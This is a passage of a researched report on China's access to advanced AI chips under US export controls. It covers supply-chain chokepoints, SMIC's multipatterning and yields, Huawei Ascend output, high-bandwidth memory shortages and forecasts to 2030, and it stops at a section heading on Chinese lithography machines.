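# China's options after a US-led chip cutoff, and whether any of them, including seizing Taiwan's chip factories, would restore access

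## What China was cut off from, and what restoring access would mean

Since 2018 the United States and several of its allies have restricted China's purchases of the world's most advanced computer chips and the machines that make them. Since October 2022 the main target has been AI chips, the processors that companies install by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. Examples include Nvidia's H200 and Huawei's Ascend. China can make such chips at home, get more use out of those it has, buy or rent them through third countries, or bargain for licences. It can also put pressure on Taiwan, home of TSMC, the world's largest foundry (a company that manufactures chips designed by others), or try to take the island by force. Whether any of these would restore China's access depends on what it has lost, and much of that lies outside Taiwan.

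### From design to finished chip

An AI chip begins as a design. Engineers at a company such as Nvidia or Huawei lay out tens of billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, which simulates the circuit and converts it into patterns that a factory can print. The leading suppliers are Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens. Siemens is German, but *The Chain of Peace* (Pham and Scholten, 2026) still counts the industry as overwhelmingly American.

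The design then goes to a foundry. In its chip factory, or fab, machines build up the circuit on a disc of silicon by laying down a thin film, printing a pattern on it and etching away the unwanted parts, repeating these steps for weeks. Generations of manufacturing processes are called nodes and named in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers meaning denser, more efficient chips. TSMC fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The most advanced foundry in mainland China is SMIC, which has made 7 nm chips for Huawei. TSMC reached 7 nm in 2018, and MERICS's *Semiconductors*, an overview from a German institute that studies China, puts SMIC's lag at roughly five years.

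Much of that lag is due to lithography, the printing step. Older machines print with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light and are sold by both ASML of the Netherlands and Japanese firms. Newer machines print finer patterns with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML sells them. AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* puts their price at more than $100 million each. ASML relies on two German companies to make them, TRUMPF for the light source and Zeiss for the optics. A fab without EUV can still reach 7 nm by printing each fine layer in several passes with DUV, but every extra pass takes time and adds chances for error.

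AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because a processor does no work while it waits for data. HBM consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in the same package, according to *AI chip components documentation* by the research group Epoch AI. SK hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States are the leading makers. China's share of the world memory market has risen from 0.6% to 5% in four years, by MERICS's figures, largely because of the Chinese company CXMT, which mainly makes older types of memory. The last step is advanced packaging, which joins the processor and memory so closely that they work as a single unit. TSMC does much of this too. HBM and packaging, rather than the processor, limited the world's output of AI chips in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

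All of these steps consume materials, some of which China could withhold. Japan supplies most of the specialty chemicals, including the light-sensitive coatings for lithography. But China has about 90% of the rare earths that chipmaking requires, and more than 5% of the equipment and materials that US chipmakers buy comes from China, as Ruberry reported in *New report shows US chip industry's reliance on China* (2026). China is also a leader in ordinary chip assembly and testing.

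A chokepoint is a step in the chip supply chain that only one or a few suppliers control and that nobody else can soon take over. Pham and Scholten argue that all of these suppliers are necessary and that none of them, including TSMC, is sufficient alone. That seems right for the most advanced chips, but less so for chips a few nodes behind, since SMIC has made 7 nm chips without EUV.

A country can "hold" a step in the supply chain through its companies or its territory. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, count the two separately. Vietnamese firms hold one position in their count, while Vietnamese territory hosts four, largely under foreign ownership. They write that neither kind of link establishes government control by itself. A fab in Taiwan that runs on Dutch machines, German optics, Japanese chemicals and American software depends on the consent of whoever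 governs Taiwan and at least four other governments.

### The controls since 2018

The United States first targeted individual companies. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred ZTE, a Chinese telecoms equipment maker, from buying American components. CSIS, a Washington think tank, describes that order and the 2019 controls on Huawei as a landmark for China's national security officials. In May 2020 the department barred companies anywhere in the world from using American technology to supply Huawei without a licence, and Huawei lost TSMC as its manufacturer. From 2018, American officials also urged the Netherlands to keep EUV machines from SMIC. AI Frontiers estimates that China would otherwise have had its first one in 2019.

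On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes and enforces export controls, moved from restricting individual firms to restricting China as a whole. Its new rules required licences for AI chips above set performance levels and for the machines that make advanced chips, and restricted Americans from helping certain Chinese fabs (Caixin, *Export Restriction Timeline*, 2025). *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) calls this a decisive shift because the rules directly targeted the computing power behind frontier AI. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips to stay below the limits, but BIS restricted those too in October 2023. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and more kinds of chipmaking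 machines. Under American pressure, the Netherlands and Japan also restricted their exports of chipmaking machines.

Since then, the US has both loosened and tightened its controls. The Trump administration lifted its restrictions on design software in July 2025, announced H200 sales in December, and moved those sales to case-by-case licensing in January 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026). It also stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, and in November 2026 BIS imposed a licence requirement on data centres abroad that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

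### What counts as access

Access means being able to use advanced AI chips, and it comes in three forms. A Chinese company can own chips, either bought legally or smuggled in. It can rent chips in someone else's data centre, often in another country, and use them over a network. Or Chinese industry can make them.

Renting can substitute well for the other two, at least technically, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use and rent most of it from cloud companies, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports. American law also left renting largely unrestricted for years. BIS used to advise that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

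Four measures are enough to compare a rented cluster in Malaysia with a fab in Shanghai: quantity, quality, speed and durability.

Quantity is the total amount of computing power, usually measured in H100-equivalents, after an Nvidia chip that went on sale in 2022. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. China bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025. Each has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic power, so together they come to roughly 224,000 H100-equivalents. That calculation is from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, to count every chip in the country.

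A count of operations is a poor measure of how useful a chip is. Nvidia gave the H20 unusually fast memory, so ChinaTalk rates it as arguably better than the H100 at running trained models, even though it performs fewer operations per second. Usefulness also depends on software, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the programming tools for Chinese chips as bug-prone, poorly documented and unstable. A total in H100-equivalents therefore understates the H20's usefulness and probably overstates that of Huawei's Ascend chips.

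Speed is how soon the chips are in use. It matters more here than in most industries because the rest of the world keeps buying chips. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. At that rate, a batch that arrives eighteen months late is only a quarter as large a share of new supply as it would have been on time.

Durability is whether the supply lasts. It needs its own measure because Chinese companies have repeatedly and legally bought useful chips in bulk, and each time an American decision ended the supply. They could buy the A100 until October 2022, the A800 and H800 for about a year after that, and then the H20 until April 2025.

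Suppose that Washington licensed one shipment of 100,000 H200s and then no more. The shipment would do well on quality, since the H200 is far better than anything China makes, and on speed, since Nvidia already produces it. It would add only a modest quantity. An H200 performs about as many operations as an H100, so the shipment would add 3% or 4% to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributes to China. It would do very badly on durability of access, because the buyers could get no more chips to expand with or to replace those that failed. A Chinese production line for Ascend chips has nearly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. It is slow to build and its chips are worse, but it is hard for a foreign government to shut down, provided that its machines keep running.

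### Partial controls and a full cutoff

Because of that proviso, every option should be judged in two cases. The first is the partial controls in force in December 2026, which still allow much trade. Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, 34% of the market, according to figures from the research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. (IDC did not specify whether the count includes smuggled chips.) The specific restrictions on SMIC apply to technology below 10 nm and allow trade at 14 nm and above, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* explains. Foreign toolmakers held nearly two thirds of China's market for chipmaking equipment in 2025, though Chinese firms' share had risen to about 35% from 25% a year earlier, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors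 Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*.

Under partial controls, China goes without some chips by its own government's choice. Chinese companies need Beijing's approval to import the Nvidia chips that Washington allows, and CSIS reports that officials have encouraged avoiding American chips "unless absolutely necessary". Low purchases in 2026 are therefore a poor guide to how much China could buy.

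The second case is a full cutoff, in which the United States and its allies stop supplying advanced chips, machines, spare parts, materials, software and servicing. This case is hypothetical, and China's options fare differently in it. Under partial controls, a Chinese fab with Dutch, Japanese and American machines can expand because it can still order many of the parts and chemicals it needs and call in the manufacturer's engineers. In a full cutoff, it would have only the supplies it had stockpiled. Output would fall as parts wore out, but how fast is a guess because no industry of this size has been through a full cutoff. China can bargain over the number and terms of licences only while Washington issues some. After a full cutoff, it would have to bargain for an end to the cutoff itself, which would require much larger concessions.

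A full cutoff would help Chinese chipmakers find customers. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them. According to CSIS, Beijing pressed companies for decades to buy Chinese chips, with disappointing results until the export controls gave those companies their own reason to buy them. If the last Nvidia sales stopped, Huawei would no longer have to win customers over, but it would have trouble making enough chips for them.

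### How far behind China starts

The two most quoted estimates of China's AI computing power both use the figure 14%, but one compares China with the United States and the other gives China's share of the world total. The research firm Bernstein put China's computing power in 2025 at 14% of the American level, according to a Wall Street Journal report that the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網 relayed in *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*. The article gives neither a method nor a margin of error. In *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, the Federal Reserve economist Haag (2025) puts the world shares at 74% for the United States, 14% for China and 4.8% for the European Union. Pham and Scholten cite the Chinese share as about 15%. On Haag's figures, China has 19% of the American level, a third more than Bernstein's estimate.

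Haag's numbers come from a list of known AI supercomputers up to July 2025 that covers only 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. The list is not a fair sample, because American and Chinese operators are not equally open about what they own. Haag says the indicators for China's high-end computing are unreliable and that smuggling may lead analysts to underestimate it. In a later note, the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds.

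A better baseline came in October 2026, when Epoch AI used customs records to track the chips themselves. This is possible because almost all advanced AI chips go through packaging in Taiwan, as 何 reported in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (2026). Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. China's share is therefore about 14% of the American share, which agrees with Bernstein, though the two may not cover the same period. By number of chips, China's share is higher, about 18%, because the average chip that reaches China is much weaker than the average chip elsewhere.

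Estimates based on ownership are lower still. In *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Using Stanford HAI's world total of 17.1 million, adding the smuggled chips would raise China's share to about 9% at the median, with a range of 7% to 15%. The median estimate would account for most of the gap between the 5% and 10% figures.

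ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100-equivalents is the broadest, since it includes computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. The newsletter reached this figure both by adding up supply and by working back from what Chinese models need, and it gives a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million for the supply count. The estimate is 14% of ChinaTalk's world total of 20 million, with a range of 9% to 24%. The range is wide mostly because nobody has good records of rented and smuggled chips.

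China probably has about a tenth of the world's AI computing power within its borders and access to somewhat more. The United States has over 70%, and its share is rising, as it received 78% of the computing power added worldwide in the first half of 2026. These figures don't show how much of the capacity is in use. Haag cites Chinese press reports from March 2025 that up to 80% of China's newly built computing resources stood idle, many of them in badly sited or substandard data centres.

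Fully restoring access would put Chinese companies back where most of them stood in the summer of 2022, when they could order the best chip on the market in whatever quantity they could pay for. A more modest aim would be to keep a tenth of the world's supply, but even that would be demanding. The computing power of new AI chips has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that rate, China would have to obtain about 2.5 times as much each year as the year before, which a single shipment or a captured warehouse could not provide. It would need sources that keep growing.

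## Making AI chips in China with the machines it already has

China would keep the lithography machines already in Shanghai even if Washington cancelled chip export licences overnight. SMIC has shipped 7 nm-class chips without EUV since 2022, and Huawei expects to ship about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, more than any other Chinese designer. How much access these chips provide depends on the share of SMIC's chips that work, on how each compares with an Nvidia chip, and on memory.

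### Printing fine lines with DUV

A lithography machine shines light through a mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer, onto a wafer with a light-sensitive coating. In one pass, DUV light can print parallel lines as close as about 80 nm apart, measured from the start of one line to the start of the next. The densest layers of a 7 nm-class chip need lines 40 nm apart or closer.

To fit lines closer together, SMIC first prints temporary ridges at a wide spacing and coats them with a thin film. Etching strips the film from every flat surface but leaves it on the sides of the ridges, and another step removes the ridges. Two thin walls remain where each ridge stood, at half the original spacing, and they act as a stencil for the final lines. Engineers call this double patterning. Repeating the process with the walls in place of the ridges gives quadruple patterning, at a quarter of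 the original spacing.

Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, reconstructed these steps for N+3, SMIC's newest process, from electron-microscope images of a Huawei phone chip. The steps had turned ridges 128 nm apart into silicon fins, the upright strips that carry a transistor's current, 32 nm apart. The lowest layer of wiring, with lines 32.5 nm apart, also appears to have needed quadruple patterning. In TSMC's comparable process, N6, the lines in that layer are about 40 nm apart and need only double patterning.

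Each extra round requires more film, more etching and often another mask, which has to line up almost perfectly with the layers below it because a slight misalignment can ruin the chip. The extra rounds also take time. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026), while TSMC needs about three for similar processes.

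### What the teardowns found

SMIC doesn't publish the specifications of N+3, so the best evidence comes from laboratories that buy Huawei phones, cut up the processors and measure them. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified the Kirin 9030 phone processor as an N+3 chip and described the process as a shrunken version of SMIC's 7 nm technology, still well short of TSMC's and Samsung's 5 nm. Ahmad and Wagner, of the research firm SemiAnalysis, examined the same processor six months later and called N+3 SMIC's third-generation 7 nm process.

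Other sources class N+3 as more advanced. American Affairs' *Innovation under Pressure* (2026) cites a trade-press report that N+3 is a 5 nm-class process in volume production. It also cites rumours in China that any real 5 nm chips were coming from TSMC through third parties. Epoch AI calls N+3 a 7 nm process in one place and gives it the density of a 5–6 nm process in another.

Most of this is a disagreement about names, because node names no longer match any physical dimension of the chip. Transistor density is a better guide. Ahmad and Wagner measured 113 million transistors per square millimetre on N+3 and 108 million on TSMC's N6, which belongs to the 7 nm family despite its name. The TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips has about 224 million, by Epoch AI's figures. N+3 is therefore a very good 7 nm process, but it has only about half the density of the TSMC process it has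 to compete with.

Density makes N+3 look somewhat better than it is, because it doesn't measure power use. The fastest core in the Kirin 9030 draws 4.5 watts, while Apple's low-power core does 20% more integer work on 1 watt. Part of that gap comes from Apple's better design, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute part of it to the N+3 process. They think SMIC could take one more conventional step, to a hypothetical N+4 about as dense as TSMC's 5 nm process. They expect that step to be harder than the last one, because more layers would need quadruple patterning. Epoch AI doubts that SMIC will get beyond a 5 nm equivalent before the end of the decade.

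### How many chips on a wafer work

A phone processor is small. The pieces of silicon in an AI chip, called dies, are several times larger, and a single defect can ruin a whole die. If defects land on the wafer at random, the average number per die is the die's area A multiplied by the defect density D. The yield is the chance that a die has no defects at all:

yield = e^(−A × D)

If defects double from 0.1 to 0.2 per cm², SMIC gets about half as many Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025, from the same machines, wafers and time. Each die in the 910C covers about 6.65 cm², and the share of dies that work falls from about 51% to 26%. A standard 300 mm wafer has room for about 80 dies, so it gives 41 good ones at the lower defect rate and 21 at the higher. Each 910C needs two dies, so a wafer makes only 20 chips at the lower rate and 10 at the higher.

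Huawei's newer Ascend 950 has two dies of about 4 cm² each, and Epoch AI thinks that Huawei shrank them to improve yield. The formula shows how much this helps:

| | 910C die (6.65 cm²) | 950 die (4 cm²) |
|---|---|---|
| Dies that fit on a wafer | 80 | 140 |
| Good dies at 0.1 defects per cm² | 41 | 94 |
| Good dies at 0.2 defects per cm² | 21 | 63 |
| Good dies at 0.26 defects per cm² | 14 | 49 |

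At 0.2 defects per cm², the smaller dies give about 80% more working silicon per wafer, but each chip has less computing power.

SMIC keeps its defect density secret. The last row of the table is based on Epoch AI's assumption that 70% of Huawei's phone processors work, which implies 0.26 defects per cm². American Affairs reports that fewer than ten of the roughly sixty Ascend dies on a wafer are good, which implies a little over 0.2 defects per cm² at best. The two figures are in the same range, though neither is a measurement.

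TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicted that low yields would make N+3 unviable for data-centre chips. Huawei's Ascend 950PR nonetheless entered mass production in early 2026. Epoch AI and Tom's Hardware both report that it uses N+3, though American Affairs puts the 950 on the older N+2. TechInsights may still be right that N+3 is commercially unviable for these chips, but a government that treats AI chips as a strategic good can pay for wafers on which most of the dies fail.

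### Huawei's output in Nvidia equivalents

The figure of 1.5 million chips comes from unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal report, relayed by 聯合新聞網. It would be about twice the 2025 total, and about 750,000 of the chips would be Ascend 950s. Epoch AI reached the same total by estimating how many chips Huawei's various memory supplies could support. Its estimate consists of 750,000 of the 950PR, 320,000 of the 950DT, which has faster memory, and 430,000 of the older 910C.

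Some forecasts count dies instead of chips, which can double the number. A Bloomberg forecast for 2026, relayed by Particle News, was for up to 1.6 million Ascend dies, or about 800,000 chips if each chip holds two dies.

Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100-equivalents. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei is making about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power, so its total computing power is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the favourable end of Epoch AI's error range, the share is only 6%.

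This is still a lot of computing power for China. It would add nearly a third to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk estimates the country has. But Nvidia will make more in 2026 alone than the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide.

Epoch AI puts a single Ascend 950 at half the arithmetic performance of an H100, while Tom's Hardware places the 950PR between the H100 and the better H200. Much of the difference probably comes from the number format. The 950 performs 1 quadrillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and 2 quadrillion on 4-bit numbers. The H100 performs about 2 quadrillion on 8-bit numbers and has no native 4-bit mode, so the 950 matches it only when 4-bit operations on the 950 are compared with 8-bit operations on the H100.

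Huawei makes up for weak chips by wiring more of them together. Its new SuperPoDs join up to 8,192 in one fast network, compared with 72 in Nvidia's current racks, and Epoch AI considers large systems the area where Huawei is most competitive. However, traffic between distant chips has to share links, and Huawei hasn't published figures showing how much this slows the system down. An earlier Huawei system with 384 chips also draws nearly four times as much power as a comparable Nvidia one, according to Tom's Hardware. Larger systems don't ease the chip shortage either, since each one uses more chips.

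Software problems probably lower the real total further. Huawei sent engineers to help DeepSeek, the Chinese AI developer, train its R2 model on Ascend chips, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia, as Epoch AI recounts. DeepSeek's later V4 model does run on Ascend, and DeepSeek gave Huawei early access so that its engineers could tune their software for it. This is good evidence that the chips can run finished models. The evidence that they can train advanced models is thinner. American Affairs reports that Zhipu and China Telecom both claimed in January 2026 to have done so on Huawei hardware alone.

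### A large share of a supply-limited market

Chinese chips look far stronger by market share. In June 2026 the research firm TrendForce forecast that Chinese suppliers would take 56% of China's AI server market that year, up from 46% (Deng, 2026, *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*). Chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves would take another 23%, leaving 21% for foreign suppliers. By August TrendForce expected a domestic share of 90% (Tom's Hardware, *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*).

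Estimates of Nvidia's share of the Chinese market vary widely. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May that its share had dropped to zero. Bernstein forecast 8% for the year, and IDC counted 34% in the first half. Some of the difference must come from what each figure includes, because chips that reach China unofficially don't appear in Nvidia's own sales. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, says that Ascend now outsells Nvidia in China, but Kiến Thức's *Chip AI Ascend của Huawei vượt qua Nvidia tại Trung Quốc* notes that this is Huawei's own estimate, given without sales figures.

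Even a share of 90% would say little about access. China's market took about 4 million AI chips in 2025, of which 2.2 million came from Nvidia and 160,000 from AMD, by the TrendForce figures in Tom's Hardware. Had those two companies sold nothing, the Chinese share would have jumped from 41% to 100% without a single extra Chinese chip, and buyers would have had 59% fewer chips. TrendForce expects shipments of high-end Chinese AI chips to grow by more than 83% in 2026. If all Chinese AI chips grew that fast, they would reach about 3 million, still a million short of what the market took in 2025. (The loss in computing power would be smaller than the loss in chips, since many of the Nvidia chips were probably slow H20s.)

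"Domestic" also refers to who designed the chip. A teardown of the 910C found processor dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK hynix, so part of the Chinese share consists of Chinese-branded chips with foreign parts. Xu has no plans for large exports because Huawei can't fill its orders at home, which is a better sign than that share of how supply compares with demand.

### Why memory may run out before processors

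Demand for the Ascend 950 exceeds supply, but a rough calculation suggests that SMIC is not the bottleneck. Epoch AI's figure of 1.07 million Ascend 950s requires 2.14 million good dies. At 49 good dies per wafer (the last row of the table), that takes about 44,000 wafers. Chinese fabs produced about 30,000 advanced wafers a month last year, according to the Wall Street Journal, so they could make that many in around six weeks, before any losses in packaging.

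If yields are as bad as American Affairs reports, with eight good dies per wafer, the same order would take up all that capacity for nine months. SMIC would have little left for Huawei's phones or other AI chip designers. Which part runs out first therefore depends on a yield that outsiders can only guess at. Epoch AI assumes memory will run out first, and treats its forecasts as upper limits in case processors or packaging turn out to be scarcer.

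Memory may well be the bottleneck. Chinese companies have made ordinary memory chips for years, but high-bandwidth memory stacks eight or more of them and connects them with thousands of vertical wires. Losses compound with every layer. If each layer had a 95% chance of being added without a defect, 66% of eight-layer stacks and 54% of twelve-layer stacks would work.

CXMT, the Chinese company closest to making HBM in quantity, has missed its early targets. In April 2026, ZDNet Korea's *中 D램 업체, HBM3 개발 난항…韓 추격 아직 '시기 상조'* reported that CXMT was still testing HBM3, had ordered materials only for samples and had repeatedly postponed mass production. By then, Samsung, SK hynix and Micron were moving on to HBM4, the next generation. In September, The Information reported that CXMT was making small quantities of HBM3E, an improved HBM3, at low yields. CXMT planned to expand in 2027, according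 to Asianet Newsable's *MU And SNDK's Nascent Rebound Faces A New Test*, and two Chinese chip designers, Cambricon and Alibaba's T-Head, were testing the product. *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (Downing, 2026) reported that no Chinese company was making HBM in volume as of late November.

That makes Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese HBM in 2026 look optimistic. Without those chips, Huawei's estimated output falls from just under 4% of Nvidia's to a little over 3%. The shortfall would matter more in 2027, because Epoch AI expects Chinese firms' stockpile of foreign HBM to be gone by then.

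Huawei says it has two versions of its own HBM. The 950PR chip carries 128 GB of HiBL 1.0, which can move 1.6 TB per second, and the 950DT carries up to 144 GB of HiZQ 2.0, which can move 4 TB per second. Huawei has never said who makes either version. Tom's Hardware names CXMT as Huawei's partner, but Downing still describes the source as unnamed.

Epoch AI suspects that HiBL, the memory in the 950PR, isn't HBM. In a purported photograph of the chip, the memory sits too far from the processor, which suggests something closer to the cheaper, slower memory used in phones, a type that CXMT already makes in large numbers. This would explain why Huawei split the 950 into two versions. When a model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece, and the chip has to reread the model's parameters from memory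 for every piece. Slow memory does much less harm in the first stage, and Huawei sells the 950PR, which makes up half of its 2026 output, for that stage.

The 950DT, which handles the writing stage and training, is scarce. The HBM shortage has pushed its price above 250,000 yuan ($37,000), according to a Reuters report relayed by Inc. Russia. At the $20,000 price Epoch AI had assumed, Nvidia's B300 offered about 3.4 times as much arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT. At the new price, it offers about six times as much. DeepSeek plans to install 160,000 950DTs in Inner Mongolia, according to OhmyNews' *화웨이·딥시크가 정의하는 '차세대 데이터센터'*, which is half of Epoch AI's estimate of all 950DTs for 2026.

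### Plans and forecasts to 2030

Chinese chipmakers plan to raise advanced production from last year's 30,000 wafers a month to more than 500,000 by 2030, the Wall Street Journal reports. Tom's Hardware gives the same target, with an interim goal of 100,000. American Affairs estimates that total capacity could approach 100,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, including new Huawei fabs and a second foundry, Hua Hong. Tom's Hardware forecasts 50,000 to 60,000 or somewhat more, even though its figure covers all chips made at 22 nm and below.

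Ahmad and Wagner report that the Chinese government has directed SMIC to license its two newest processes to Hua Hong, so sanctions on SMIC alone will have less effect than they used to.

American Affairs gives an upper limit of 3 million AI chips a year, based on 100,000 wafers with thirty good dies each. But 100,000 wafers is only one month's production at the capacity the article forecasts, so the limit would be far higher with enough memory and no other customers. The article also reports fewer than ten good dies per wafer for the Ascend, which is hard to reconcile with its figure of thirty.

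The 2030 target of 500,000 advanced wafers a month is well beyond what China's present machines can make. American Affairs estimates that SMIC has enough DUV machines from ASML to make about 70,000 a month. Meeting the target would require several times as many machines, which China would have to import or learn to build.

Memory capacity is growing quickly too. CXMT took 9% of the world's revenue from DRAM, the memory stacked to make HBM, in the third quarter of 2026, up from 5% a year earlier, according to The Korea Times' *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects CXMT to have capacity for 500,000 wafers a month by 2028. The share that will go into HBM is uncertain. OhmyNews reports a plan to devote 20% of capacity to HBM in 2026, while the SemiAnalysis figures that Epoch AI uses imply 8.6% this year and 20% only in 2028.

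In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, announced that the Ascend 960DT would launch in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). The 960DT is three quarters ahead of schedule, according to *China's chip push gains momentum* (Ma, 2026) in the state-run Global Times, and Huawei plans yearly upgrades until 2029.

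Launching the 960DT earlier would give China better chips sooner but may not add much total computing power. The chip is due to have three times the memory (288 GB) and about twice the computing power of the 950DT version that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship this year. If HBM supply still limits production, switching to the 960DT would cut the total computing power Huawei can ship by about a third, unless it also offers a version with less memory.

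*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) found that the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's best data-centre chips has doubled every 1.43 years. Huawei plans to double its chips' performance twice between the 950PR in early 2026 and the Ascend 970 in late 2028, which is almost exactly the same rate. If Huawei keeps to its schedule and Nvidia keeps to its long-run pace, Huawei will remain as far behind as it is now.

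Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is the most prominent optimist. Liang told investors that Chinese AI chips are only two years behind American ones and that neither the hardware nor the software is a problem. In Liang's view, production capacity, mainly in advanced processes, is the constraint from 2026 to 2028, and Liang expects it to ease considerably in about five years. DeepSeek has tied its plans to Huawei's chips, so Liang has reason to sound confident, but also knows from experience what they can do.

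An American Affairs article argues that the US chokepoint strategy has failed, mainly because it helped Chinese toolmakers. Before 2022, Chinese fabs had little reason to buy inferior Chinese machines. The controls forced them to, which gave toolmakers such as Naura and AMEC years of practice on real production lines that they would not otherwise have had. The article predicts that by 2028 every new Chinese fab will be able to buy half the tools it needs from Chinese suppliers. Memory makers are learning fastest, and their experience should carry over to processors.

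Sceptics mostly accept that China is learning, but they dispute how much computing power this will produce. Bernstein expects China to remain far behind the United States in 2030. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least then. If Huawei had only Chinese-made HBM, Epoch estimates it would produce around 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028, about 1% of Nvidia's output.

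Epoch AI's figures show Huawei's gap with Nvidia either narrowing or widening, depending on whether the 2026 starting point includes chips made with foreign parts. Huawei's total output in 2026, including chips made with stockpiled and smuggled parts, is about 1/25 of Nvidia's. The portion that relies on Chinese HBM is about 1/200 of Nvidia's, rising to about 1/100 by 2028. Chinese production is therefore gaining on Nvidia, but not fast enough to replace the foreign parts that are running out.

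The main cause of the gap also shifts between 2026 and 2028, from a shortage of memory to SMIC's density limit. Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM in 2026 as Chinese suppliers can provide to Huawei, but only 11 times as much by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7 times to 9 times, so by 2028 better processors would help Huawei more than additional memory would. Huawei does better in memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models than for training them, at about 3% of Nvidia's output in 2028.

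Liang's forecast is compatible with most of this. It looks five years ahead, to 2031, and Epoch AI also expects large growth by then. In Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, Chinese memory makers reach 2 million wafers a month by the end of 2030 and use 30% of them for HBM. Huawei would then produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents a year. That is more than ten times its 2026 output, but at most 18% of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make two years earlier.

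The American Affairs article argues persuasively that the controls have built up China's toolmakers, but the toolmakers' growth doesn't show that the controls have failed to limit China's computing power. The same article describes complete freedom from American technology as "still quite distant". The shortage persists, and in November 2026 SMIC's co-chief executive Zhao Haijun said the industry expects a severe capacity crunch in 2027, lasting until mid or late 2028, according to Global Times' *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles* (2026). TrendForce's *2026 China AI Chip Industry* (2026) also finds that China's demand for computing power is outgrowing its supply.

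### What a full cutoff would change

All of these forecasts assume something like the partial controls. In a full cutoff, SMIC would have to keep its ASML machines running without ASML's help, and it would need Chinese lithography machines to expand.

Chinese memory makers already have some experience of working without American suppliers. CXMT has had no new American equipment since January 2025, and YMTC, China's main maker of storage chips, has had neither American machines nor American servicing since 2022. Both have kept growing, but with help from other foreign suppliers, particularly Japanese ones, who would also leave in a full cutoff.

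Huawei plans to get around the density limit by stacking two layers of processor circuitry, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and hopes to match the density of a 1.4 nm process by 2031. It already uses the technique in a phone chip, but the first Ascend with it isn't due until 2030. This approach is also vulnerable to defects, because a stack works only if both of its dies work. At the defect density in the last row of the table, about half of all stacked pairs of phone-sized dies would work, but only around 1% of pairs of the largest AI dies would.

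The machines that bond the layers come mainly from Besi of the Netherlands and EV Group of Austria, and current export controls don't cover them. Chinese customers appear to be buying while they can. They accounted for 45% of Besi's sales in the last quarter of 2025, up from about 27% in the first half of the year. A full cutoff would end those purchases four years before the first stacked Ascend is due. Naura unveiled a Chinese bonding machine in March 2026 but hasn't yet shown that the machine can bond large AI dies at high yield.

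## Building Chinese lithography machines

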